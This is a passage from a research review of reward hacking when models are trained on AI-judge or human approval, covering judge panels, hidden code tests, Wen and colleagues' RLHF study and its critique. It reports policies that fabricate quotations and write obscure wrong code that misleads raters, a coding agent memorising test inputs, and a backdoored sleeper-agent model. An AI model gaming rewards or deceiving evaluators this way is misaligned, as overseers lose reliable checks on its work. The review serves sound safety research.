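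A panel that accepts an answer only when judges from all three families agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, hardly fewer than Llama did alone. The average over three runs was 65%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47%. The panel did worse when its verdict was used as the training reward. Its false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

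Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If plausibility is the only thing they share, and each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then an answer that is plausible enough will pass any voting rule. This is a theorem, but its assumptions are strong. Pairs of judges were moderately correlated on wrong answers (0.29 to 0.38), and the argument doesn't cover a judge with a different source of evidence, such as one that runs a calculation.

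Judges can also share the mistake of rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to be strict, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On questions outside its training set, the Llama model trained on that judge's verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges made the same mistakes. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, and an average perceived-actual gap could miss it too, since wrongly rejected answers lower the gap.

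### Making the judge answer first

In the standard prompt, Zhou already told the judge to solve the problem independently. In a firmer version, Zhou told it to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain. On the 128-question sample, the judge with this firmer prompt still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

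Under this rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Suppose that the judge's answer does not depend on the policy's, and that the judge correctly solves a share *s* of the problems that the policy got wrong. Then

$$F \le 1 - s$$

With *s* = 0.93, the false positive rate can be at most 0.07, and it should usually be lower because two solvers who are both wrong often give different numbers. The judge that Zhou had merely told to recompute had a false positive rate ten times this limit. Either it skipped the calculation, or seeing the answer influenced its result.

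The 1.2% is about one wrong answer in so small a sample, but a larger test gave a similar rate. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, the matching rule accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. With Llama as the judge, answering first raised discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91. Zhou also used the blind version as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy stayed flat in those runs too.

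This remedy would often be harder to apply than the set-up suggests. The policy was right a fifth of the time only because it could not reason, while the judge could solve nearly every problem and so was close to being an answer key. The judges may also have had different amounts of room to reason. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens and could return only two scores and an explanation, whereas in a later rerun the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. Some of the improvement could come from this extra room rather than from the order of the steps. Testing an ordinary judge with an equal budget would settle this.

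Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps less on harder tasks. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and used best-of-*n*, with hidden unit tests determining which programs were correct. When the same small model judged the programs, the gap grew from 20 points with one draw to 59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 38 points at 16 draws, which fell to 23 when it committed to a solution first. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

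*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested 11 models on 21 sets of tasks and found that skill at answering was only weakly related to skill at judging. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference strengthened the relationship. A judge that answers first therefore judges roughly as well as it does the task, which helps a strong solver and can hurt a weak one. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it does not carry over directly to essays or advice.

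### How general the large gap is

By simple arithmetic, the gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. Zhou presents this limit as a falsifiable bound that the experiments confirm, but the only empirical finding is how far the gap falls below it.

Zhou also calculates the limit from accuracy before training, but that version can fail because accuracy may drop during training. It fails in Wang's experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write out solutions to GSM8K problems. Separate, frozen models judged the solutions. Wang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several outputs for each prompt and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely.

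| Policy | Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Approval, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

With the OLMo judge the gap reached 98 points, far above the 67 that the starting accuracy would allow.

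Wang's results matter more as an independent test without the JSON format. Approval rose in all 11 pairings of policy and judge for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer that laid out every step of a problem correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer of the errors. In a control that used the answer key as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward seems to be why that policy failed to improve. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the key.

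The 74-point gap depends on an unusual policy, one that couldn't reason before answering. When Zhou let the policy reason, accuracy on school math rose to between 76% and 88%, and the gap after self-play was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, 89% of answers were truthful and the judge's approval rate was four points lower. Higher accuracy leaves less room for a gap, but that explains only some of the difference. On difficult competition problems with reasoning allowed, accuracy was 64%, so the gap could have been as large as 36 points, but it was 9 before any self-play. Even when reasoning freely, the policy solved only 30% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and the gap there was 28 points before any optimization.

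The result also varies between runs and with the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. In the best-of-16 programming test, a Llama judge underrated the selected programs by 11 points with a strict prompt and overrated them by 72 points with a lenient one, although the pool of programs and the hidden tests were the same.

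Training on an AI judge's approval can work in some settings. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model that began at 72.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using a reward based on a judge's confidence and no reference answers. After 100 steps the model scored 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for the same training with the answer key. Training with a simpler judge built on the same underlying model raised the score to 75.5%.

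### Visible and hidden tests for code

For programs, automatic tests often replace the judge. Researchers can then split the tests into a visible set, which determines the reward, and a fuller hidden set, which serves as the truth standard. "Visible" means that the training process uses the tests, whether or not the model ever reads them. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests. Fluent explanations don't affect test results, so the false positives are programs that fail only on inputs or conditions the visible tests don't check.

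Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems with a deliberately incomplete set of tests. The pass rate on these visible tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on hidden tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with reward models, but this study used program behavior as the ground truth.

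Around step 180, when 40% of the model's programs passed at least 80% of the visible tests but fewer than 10% of the hidden ones, Beigi and colleagues began training a copy of the model on the complete tests. The share of such programs fell to 6% within 20 steps. But when they switched another copy back to the incomplete tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, the share took only 22 steps to return to 25%, compared with 164 steps the first time.

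Those researchers had left known loopholes in the tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the ordinary weaknesses of a commonly used test suite, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a standard benchmark. One group of 1.5-billion-parameter policies received its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 additional machine-generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward, but on new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the groups differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

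The wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of error. So the policy scored better on the weak tests than it deserved, but training did not noticeably increase its exploitation of them. Some of the disputed programs were correct, and the additional tests wrongly failed them. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training.

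Weak tests did more harm in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained models to fix bugs in real software. It compared original and strengthened tests on 4,889 tasks, each of which had original tests that would have passed at least one plausible but wrong fix. The model rewarded with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of the problems in a separate benchmark after 200 steps, while the one rewarded with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The harm was probably greater than in Zhang's result because all these tasks had weak tests, compared with 77 of Zhang's 250. However, most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single run.

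A gap between visible and hidden test scores does not show why a program failed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating, and looks for signs such as answers copied from the visible tests. The same caution applies to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which calls this difference a "reward hacking gap". In that study, coding agents built whole programs, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. The models were not trained, but the agents repeatedly revised their programs against the visible tests. Nearly all the agents ended with almost perfect visible scores, and the 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Some agents did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead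 of a compiler. But weaker models had wider gaps, as one would expect if many of them had simply failed to make the parts work together.

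## Human raters before and after preference training

An AI judge's mistakes do not show whether people would make the same ones. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this with 45 paid raters in about 150 hours of evaluation. The raters accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were wrong about as often as before. The raters also made more mistakes in all three versions of the experiment.

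### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Of the four options, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. Accuracy depended only on the choice, not on the quality of the argument.

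The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained it to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then optimized it by PPO in two runs with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate people's ratings of answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, in which judges had no time limit. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Because Chatbot Arena is a widely accepted source of human feedback, misleading behavior in a policy trained on it is harder to attribute to an unusual reward.

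For programming, the researchers used problems from the APPS benchmark and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 2,148 reference solutions. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, defined as those that programs from the starting policy passed most often. In the pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 tests per program and had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The substitute reward correlated fairly well with the raters' verdicts, at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between the raters and the full set of tests.

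In this experiment, a program that passes both simple tests earns the full reward whether or not it passes the other 30 or so, so correct and incorrect programs can earn the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine a policy's behavior, links such ties to instability, in which a slight change in the reward can switch the policy abruptly from one equally rewarded strategy to another.

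### The raters and their instructions

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people on the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial of ten questions each. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming, they hired 20 students with Python experience, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten. The trials removed people who agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's, so a less carefully selected group might have been easier to fool.

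Raters on the reading task saw the question, the passage, both options and the policy's answer with its argument, and had three minutes. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of an average passage in that time, so most could only look for the parts the argument relied on. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote.

Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output. Being unsure therefore counted as an error only if the output was correct.

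Reading raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. The programming payments also depended on confidence:

| Rater's verdict on a program | Payment if correct | Payment if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly confident (75%) | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. The payments always favored claiming certainty. A rater who thought a program was equally likely to be right or wrong would earn $5 on average by answering "certain", $3 by answering "fairly confident" and $2 by answering "unsure". The payment scheme was the same for both policies, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them, but it makes the confidence ratings hard to interpret.

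The researchers chose the 250 questions for each dataset by drawing 200 on which the two policies were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 on which only one was right. Because this was not a simple random sample, they reweighted the ratings to estimate approval, accuracy and error rates for the whole dataset. The false positive rate counts only questions that both policies got wrong, so it is based on roughly 100 questions in each comparison.

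In the reading task, this restriction keeps both the question and the chosen answer the same, because each question has only one wrong option. If raters accept one policy's answer more often than the other's, the difference must come from the argument or from chance. The programming comparison is less controlled, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways and one may be nearly right.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

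| Setting | Approval, change in points | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged in either direction. (The paper's definitions of the error rate and the false positive rate use the symbol for the training reward, but the results come from human ratings.)

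With the general reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so the perceived-actual gap widened by 11.2 points. For the other two settings, Wen and colleagues state only that accuracy barely rose, so the gap widened by roughly the increase in approval. Accuracy was also low to begin with, at about 52% on the reading questions, where guessing would give 50%, and about 35% in programming. The 52% and 35% figures come from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll that found faults in how the policies were trained.

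The error rates look worse when compared with simple alternatives. Someone who tossed a coin for each output would be wrong half the time, whatever the policy's accuracy. Once the policy had been trained with the task-specific reward, raters who had read the argument and searched the passage were wrong 58.5% of the time. With the general reward, they did barely better than chance. In programming, about 35% of the programs were correct, so someone who rejected every program would have been wrong about 35% of the time. Raters did slightly better than that baseline before the policy was trained and about ten percentage points worse than it afterwards.

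The two reading settings had the same starting policy, yet its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. One reason is that the set of questions both policies got wrong also depends on the trained policy. The difference of almost six points roughly shows how much the figures depend on the choice of questions. The increases after training were about four times as large.

### Leniency or poorer discrimination

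Raters might have accepted more wrong outputs because they became more lenient toward all outputs, or because they became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The first could have happened if, for instance, training made every output more polished, which led raters to accept more outputs whether or not they were correct.

The paper does not separate these possibilities, but its published figures make it possible to do so. Let *W* be the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, *R* the share that are right and accepted, and *a* the accuracy. Raters approve of *R* + *W*. Their errors are the wrong outputs they accept and the right ones they reject, or *W* + (*a* − *R*). Adding the two rates cancels *R*, and subtracting them cancels *W*:

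$$\text{approval} + \text{error} = 2W + a$$

$$\text{approval} - \text{error} = 2R - a$$

Writing Δ for the change after training, this gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error} - \Delta a}{2}$$

$$\Delta R = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error} + \Delta a}{2}$$

If accuracy did not change, the last term is zero. The change in wrong answers accepted (*W*) is then half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, and the change in right answers accepted (*R*) is half the change in approval minus half the change in error rate. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so *W* rose by 10.8 points and *R* fell by 4.8.

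| Setting | Change in wrong outputs accepted | Change in right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programming | about +14.4 | about 0 |

All of these changes are in percentage points, with the total number of outputs as the denominator. Out of every 100 programs, raters accepted about 14 more incorrect ones after training and no more correct ones.

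Leniency alone would have raised both columns. The right-hand column had room to rise, because raters were accepting only about 65% of right programs before training, if the starting false positive rate of 29.6% held for all wrong ones. So raters mainly became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This is clearest for the task-specific reward, where they accepted fewer right answers than before.

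When accuracy is close to one half, discrimination can also be calculated as 1 minus twice the error rate. With the task-specific reward, discrimination fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, meaning that raters became more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. With the general reward, it fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. Accuracy in programming was too far from one half to use this formula, but under the same assumption about the starting false positive rate, discrimination fell from about 0.35 to 0.13.

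Any change in accuracy requires correcting the estimates. For each point that accuracy rose, the estimate for wrong outputs accepted falls by half a point and the estimate for right outputs accepted rises by half a point. With the general reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so the estimate for wrong outputs accepted becomes +9.3 instead of +8.4, and the estimate for right outputs accepted becomes +0.1 instead of +1.0. Raters then accepted about the same number of right outputs as before, but there were slightly fewer to accept, so their true positive rate rose by two or three points. Raters may have become more lenient in this setting, but any such effect was small compared with the rise of about 17 points in the false positive rate.

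An unreported gain in accuracy would not make leniency a better explanation in the other settings. Each extra point of accuracy adds only half a point to the estimate for correct outputs accepted. Raters who already accepted at least half of the correct outputs would accept at least half of the additional ones without becoming more lenient.

The estimates imply rises in the false positive rate similar in size to those that Wen and colleagues published. About half the reading answers and 65% of the programs were wrong. Dividing the changes in the middle column by these shares gives rises of about 22 percentage points for the task-specific reward, 17 for the general reward and 22 for programming. The published rises were 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3. The two sets need not match exactly, because the published rates cover only the questions that both policies got wrong.

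It is easier to explain why wrong answers became more convincing than why right answers became less convincing under the task-specific reward. Raters may have grown unsure about the kinds of arguments that had fooled them before, and unsure verdicts count as rejections. The 4.8-point fall could also be partly chance.

### Checks on the raters

Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two policies to check whether a few gullible raters had produced the increase in errors. The rate was higher after training for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired *t*-tests, used to check whether the average change per rater could plausibly be zero, gave *p*-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest of the three because only ten people took part, even though programming had the largest change in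 approval.

Raters seem to have put at least as much effort into the trained policy's outputs as into those from before training. In programming, they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies, which is weaker evidence because raters who have run out of time cannot show extra effort by taking longer.

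The researchers also trained policies on true correctness, rewarding only the right option in the reading task and only programs that passed every test in the programming task. Raters judged the results on a random 160 of the 250 questions. The policies' accuracy rose this time, so the training procedure could improve them. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did when policies were trained on imitations of human ratings. Programming raters also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

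The programming comparison is more informative because both rewards came from unit tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. In the reading task, the control differed in two ways, because its reward was accurate and ignored the argument. Raters often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure, which counted as rejection. The reading comparison therefore shows that raters accept more wrong answers when training rewards persuasive arguments, but it does not test training that rewards persuasive arguments only for right answers.

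Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill. Three minutes is short for a 5,000-token passage, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. The researchers also asked raters only whether an output was correct, and they suggest that raters giving more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

### How wrong outputs got past the raters

The raters' written explanations of their verdicts show what convinced them. In the reading task, both the starting policy and the trained ones made up evidence. The starting policy's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer, while the trained policies' looked like real support.

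One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected toward open-access journals, which are free to read. Both policies wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting policy gave a loose argument about savings and subscriptions. The trained policy presented passages as quotations from the article that included named economists and estimated gains of $1.7 billion a year for the UK and $16 billion for the US. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as the reason.

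Other arguments quoted real sentences from the passage but selected them misleadingly, so a rater who checked a quotation would find it in the text. Training also removed some obvious warning signs. The starting policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an argument, while the trained policies defended the same option throughout. Their causal errors were also harder to notice.

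In programming, incorrect programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote. In the cases Wen and colleagues describe, incorrect programs from the trained policy passed all of the rater's tests, usually three to five. These tests were not used in its training. The policy had trained on the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and what it learned also worked on the simple tests that raters wrote.

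The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more branches and loops. For a problem about a list of 1s and −1s, the starting policy put its main logic in a short function called "check", where raters could easily spot the mistake. The trained policy wrote nested loops with no helper functions. The raters couldn't follow the logic, so they resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program, whose mistake the raters had caught.

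Raters also looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that tries to read an item before the start of a list. In one problem, a ticket seller had to give change to a line of customers. The starting policy's program checked the two previous customers' banknotes even for the first person in line, which raters noticed at once. The trained policy was less likely to write code with such visible flaws, so raters lost a quick way to find errors.

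The four published examples don't show whether the trained policy's wrong programs were better or worse than the starting policy's. The trained policy's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests in two examples and more in the other two. Wrong programs are harder to catch when they are closer to correct, so some of the rise in the programming false positive rate could reflect smaller errors instead of better-hidden ones. Comparing how often raters accepted wrong programs with similar pass rates from each policy would separate the two explanations.

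After the model's preference training, raters on the reading task more often gave wrong answers 100% confidence, while those on the programming task more often gave wrong programs 75%. Wen and colleagues think the programming raters were reluctant to say that difficult code had no bugs. This is plausible, since choosing 75% cost them money on average.

### Unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call the behavior "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". The term applies only when the outputs mislead real people and the reward, training data and prompts are ordinary ones that nobody designed to produce misleading outputs. A summarizing model that earns a high automatic score with barely readable text does not qualify, because it doesn't mislead people. "I-Sophistry", with an I for "intended", covers models that researchers deliberately made misleading, for example by telling them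 to deceive or by training them on flawed code.

In both terms, "intended" refers to what the developers intended. U-Sophistry does not require the policy to have a goal of deceiving anyone, and the ratings could not show whether it had one. Whether the sophistry in this experiment was unintended is disputed. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the researchers stand by the word "unintended" but accept that "intentionality is a spectrum".

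Developers often discover reward exploitation by reading a few of a model's outputs. That check can fail if the outputs also mislead the developers. One alternative is to look for signs of misleading behavior inside the model, so Wen and colleagues tested whether a method that works on I-Sophistry also works here.

The method, called probing, trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier researchers had built a probe from two examples, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that an overlapping group of researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen flawed program had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen sound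 one. Guessing would give 50%.

Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple direction in activation space with a small neural network and tried many settings. They reported only the best setting, which favors the probe, but it still did little better than guessing on their own trained policy. They conclude that a method that detects deliberately built deception may not detect misleading behavior that arises from ordinary training.

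Despite this failure, the policy's errors may still be detectable from its internals. A sleeper agent switches between two modes of behavior, and its activations can reveal which one is active. A policy that writes a wrong program may have no such switch and may not represent the program as wrong. In that case, a probe for bad intent would have nothing to detect, and checking the program itself would be more useful.

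## The failed replication and what it leaves standing

Wen and colleagues presented their result as the outcome of a standard RLHF pipeline. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code for the reading task and published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, on the ICLR 2026 blog track. They found that the policy could rarely have known the right answer and that the reward model never saw the story. In one of the three settings, they gave both models the whole story and changed several other things, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They hired no raters, so they tested the explanation for the human errors without remeasuring the errors.

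### A policy that always chose the same letter

Chandna and colleagues planned to extend the original experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the reading task with the general reward model, which was trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The results looked like the published ones, except that in several runs the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

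If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a policy that always gives the same letter is right half the time, the same score as a policy that reads the story and misunderstands it completely. The problem was therefore visible only in a count of the letters, not in the accuracy of about 50%.

The cause was a length limit in the code, which passed only the first 482 tokens of each story to the policy, about a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code.

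To find out how much the cut mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options. They asked it which option was correct and whether the shortened story was enough to establish that unambiguously. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions.

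These figures imply a rough ceiling on accuracy. A policy that got every answerable validation question right and guessed on the others would score

$$0.136 + \frac{0.864}{2} \approx 0.57$$

The starting policy was at about 52%, so even perfect training could have added only about five points. The ceiling may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o applied a strict standard and a policy can pick up hints from the opening of a story or the wording of the options. GPT-4o chose the right option for 92% to 95% of questions when it had the full story, so it could do the task, but nobody checked its judgments of what was sufficient.

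### What the reward model could reward

The reward models had even less information. Both scored the policy's answer and argument after seeing the question and the two options, but none of the story. The task-specific model was also trained on examples without the story, so neither model could tell an invented quotation from a real one.

When discrimination is zero, accuracy drops out of the approval formula, *F* + *a*(*T* − *F*), and the policy can raise its reward only by making its outputs more acceptable, whether or not they are right. The reward models' discrimination was probably slightly above zero, since some wrong options are obviously implausible and some bad arguments contradict themselves. But it was close enough to zero that the policy gained little reward for getting the answer right, and the shortened story made the right answer hard to work out.

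This may also explain the made-up evidence. A policy that has seen only a tenth of a story can quote little of the rest. Chandna and colleagues suggest that it learned to guess and to hide the guessing with false quotations, which the reward model could not penalize.

Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code limited both problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off the end of roughly 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the policy may have written denser code to fit the limit and added branches to cover cases that the missing text might have described. Either change would make programs harder for raters to follow, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect in this setting.

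There are good reasons to share that view. The programming reward came from real tests, so it depended on what the program did. If the control policy trained on the full set of tests had the same token limits, those limits alone cannot explain why its false positive rate rose much less. This comparison does not appear in the critique.

### The three reruns

Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model. Their first run stayed close to the original set-up and had the same outcome, with the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then did a corrected run, followed by an ablation that undid one of the corrections to see how much it mattered.

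| | Reproduction | Corrected run | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
| Story shown to the policy | First 482 tokens | Whole story | Shortened story |
| Story shown to the reward model | None | Whole story | None |
| Order of the policy's output | Answer, then argument | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning, then answer |
| Reward model's instructions | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten |
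| Proxy reward | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Accuracy | Fell slightly | 49% → 72% | Stayed near 50% |

The corrected run and the ablation differ mainly in access to the story, so comparing them gives the clearest result of the reanalysis. Training on a reward model's approval produced a policy that was right far more often than chance when the story was available, but the same procedure produced almost no improvement without it. The policy from the corrected run also split its answers fairly evenly between A and B.

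Some of the 23-point gain may have come from learning to finish an answer. The published training curve runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while many responses reached the token limit before giving a letter. Guessing would score about 50%, so an accuracy of 36% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Reporting accuracy on completed answers alone would separate learning to finish from learning to read the stories better.

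The ablation is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward together with a fall in accuracy. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the ablation, before they restored the story, so something else they had changed must have removed it. Missing information therefore cannot have been sufficient to cause the reward hacking, yet their summary attributes it "entirely" to the missing information.

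The model and the prompts also changed, and the reruns cannot separate their effects. That would have required running Llama 3.1 with the original prompts or Llama 2 with the new ones. Chandna and colleagues explain that each long-context run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and that they could do only one at a time. They argue that the original result looks fragile whichever change was responsible, because the model was only slightly newer and the prompts only modestly different.

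The prompt changes were not all minor. The new instructions told the policy that a fact checker would mark each exact quotation from the story as verified and any other as unverified, and that it would lose points for unverified quotations. The reward model's instructions described the same marks. These marks target the invented evidence that had misled the original raters. If they were in use during the ablation, the reward model received some information about truth even without the story. The team also retuned the learning rate and the KL penalty by hand, and both affect how far a policy moves toward exploiting its reward.

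Whether the ablation shows reward hacking also depends on the definition. The proxy reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, so the gap between the proxy and the truth still widened. Wen and colleagues had reported almost the same pattern. If reward hacking requires accuracy to fall, the two settings that nobody reran would not count, because accuracy did not fall in them. With so few runs, the difference between the original fall of 1.8 points and no change could easily be chance. The ablation therefore shows that accuracy need not fall when the story is missing. It is unknown whether people would have accepted more of that policy's wrong answers.

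### The reply

Wen and colleagues answered in a section of the LessWrong version. They describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build to show a problem under controlled conditions, and say they designed it to have a flawed reward. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They object to calling every pipeline with an exploitable reward an intentional attempt to produce bad behavior, because almost any reward can be exploited, including ordinary models of human preference. They think the reward model's flaws differed enough from the human raters' flaws that misleading the raters was an unintended result. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

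On realism, they point out that popular training software, including the library they used, commonly truncates inputs. The largest AI companies can afford to train on long documents, but many others cannot. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article. Earlier studies of AI debate also used judges who could not read the whole story.

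The critics answer that none of this appeared in the paper, which called the pipeline standard and its practices "innocuous", and contrasted them with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues therefore believe the missing information was a bug rather than a design choice. They add that judges in the debate studies had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater.

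The charge of non-disclosure is slightly too strong. An appendix table in the paper by Wen and colleagues lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. However, the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive the start of it, so a reader could reasonably have taken the omission for shorthand. Neither the table nor the text mentions the 482-token limit or that most questions became unanswerable.

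The comparison with hurried raters is also only partly right, because the human raters could look up a quotation in the passage, while the reward model could not look up anything. A company that trains on the judgments of rushed people will get a reward that is weakly related to the truth, and in this case the relation was even weaker. Developers often truncate the occasional long input, but few would knowingly train on a dataset in which truncation had removed the evidence needed to answer almost nine in ten questions.

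### Which claims survive

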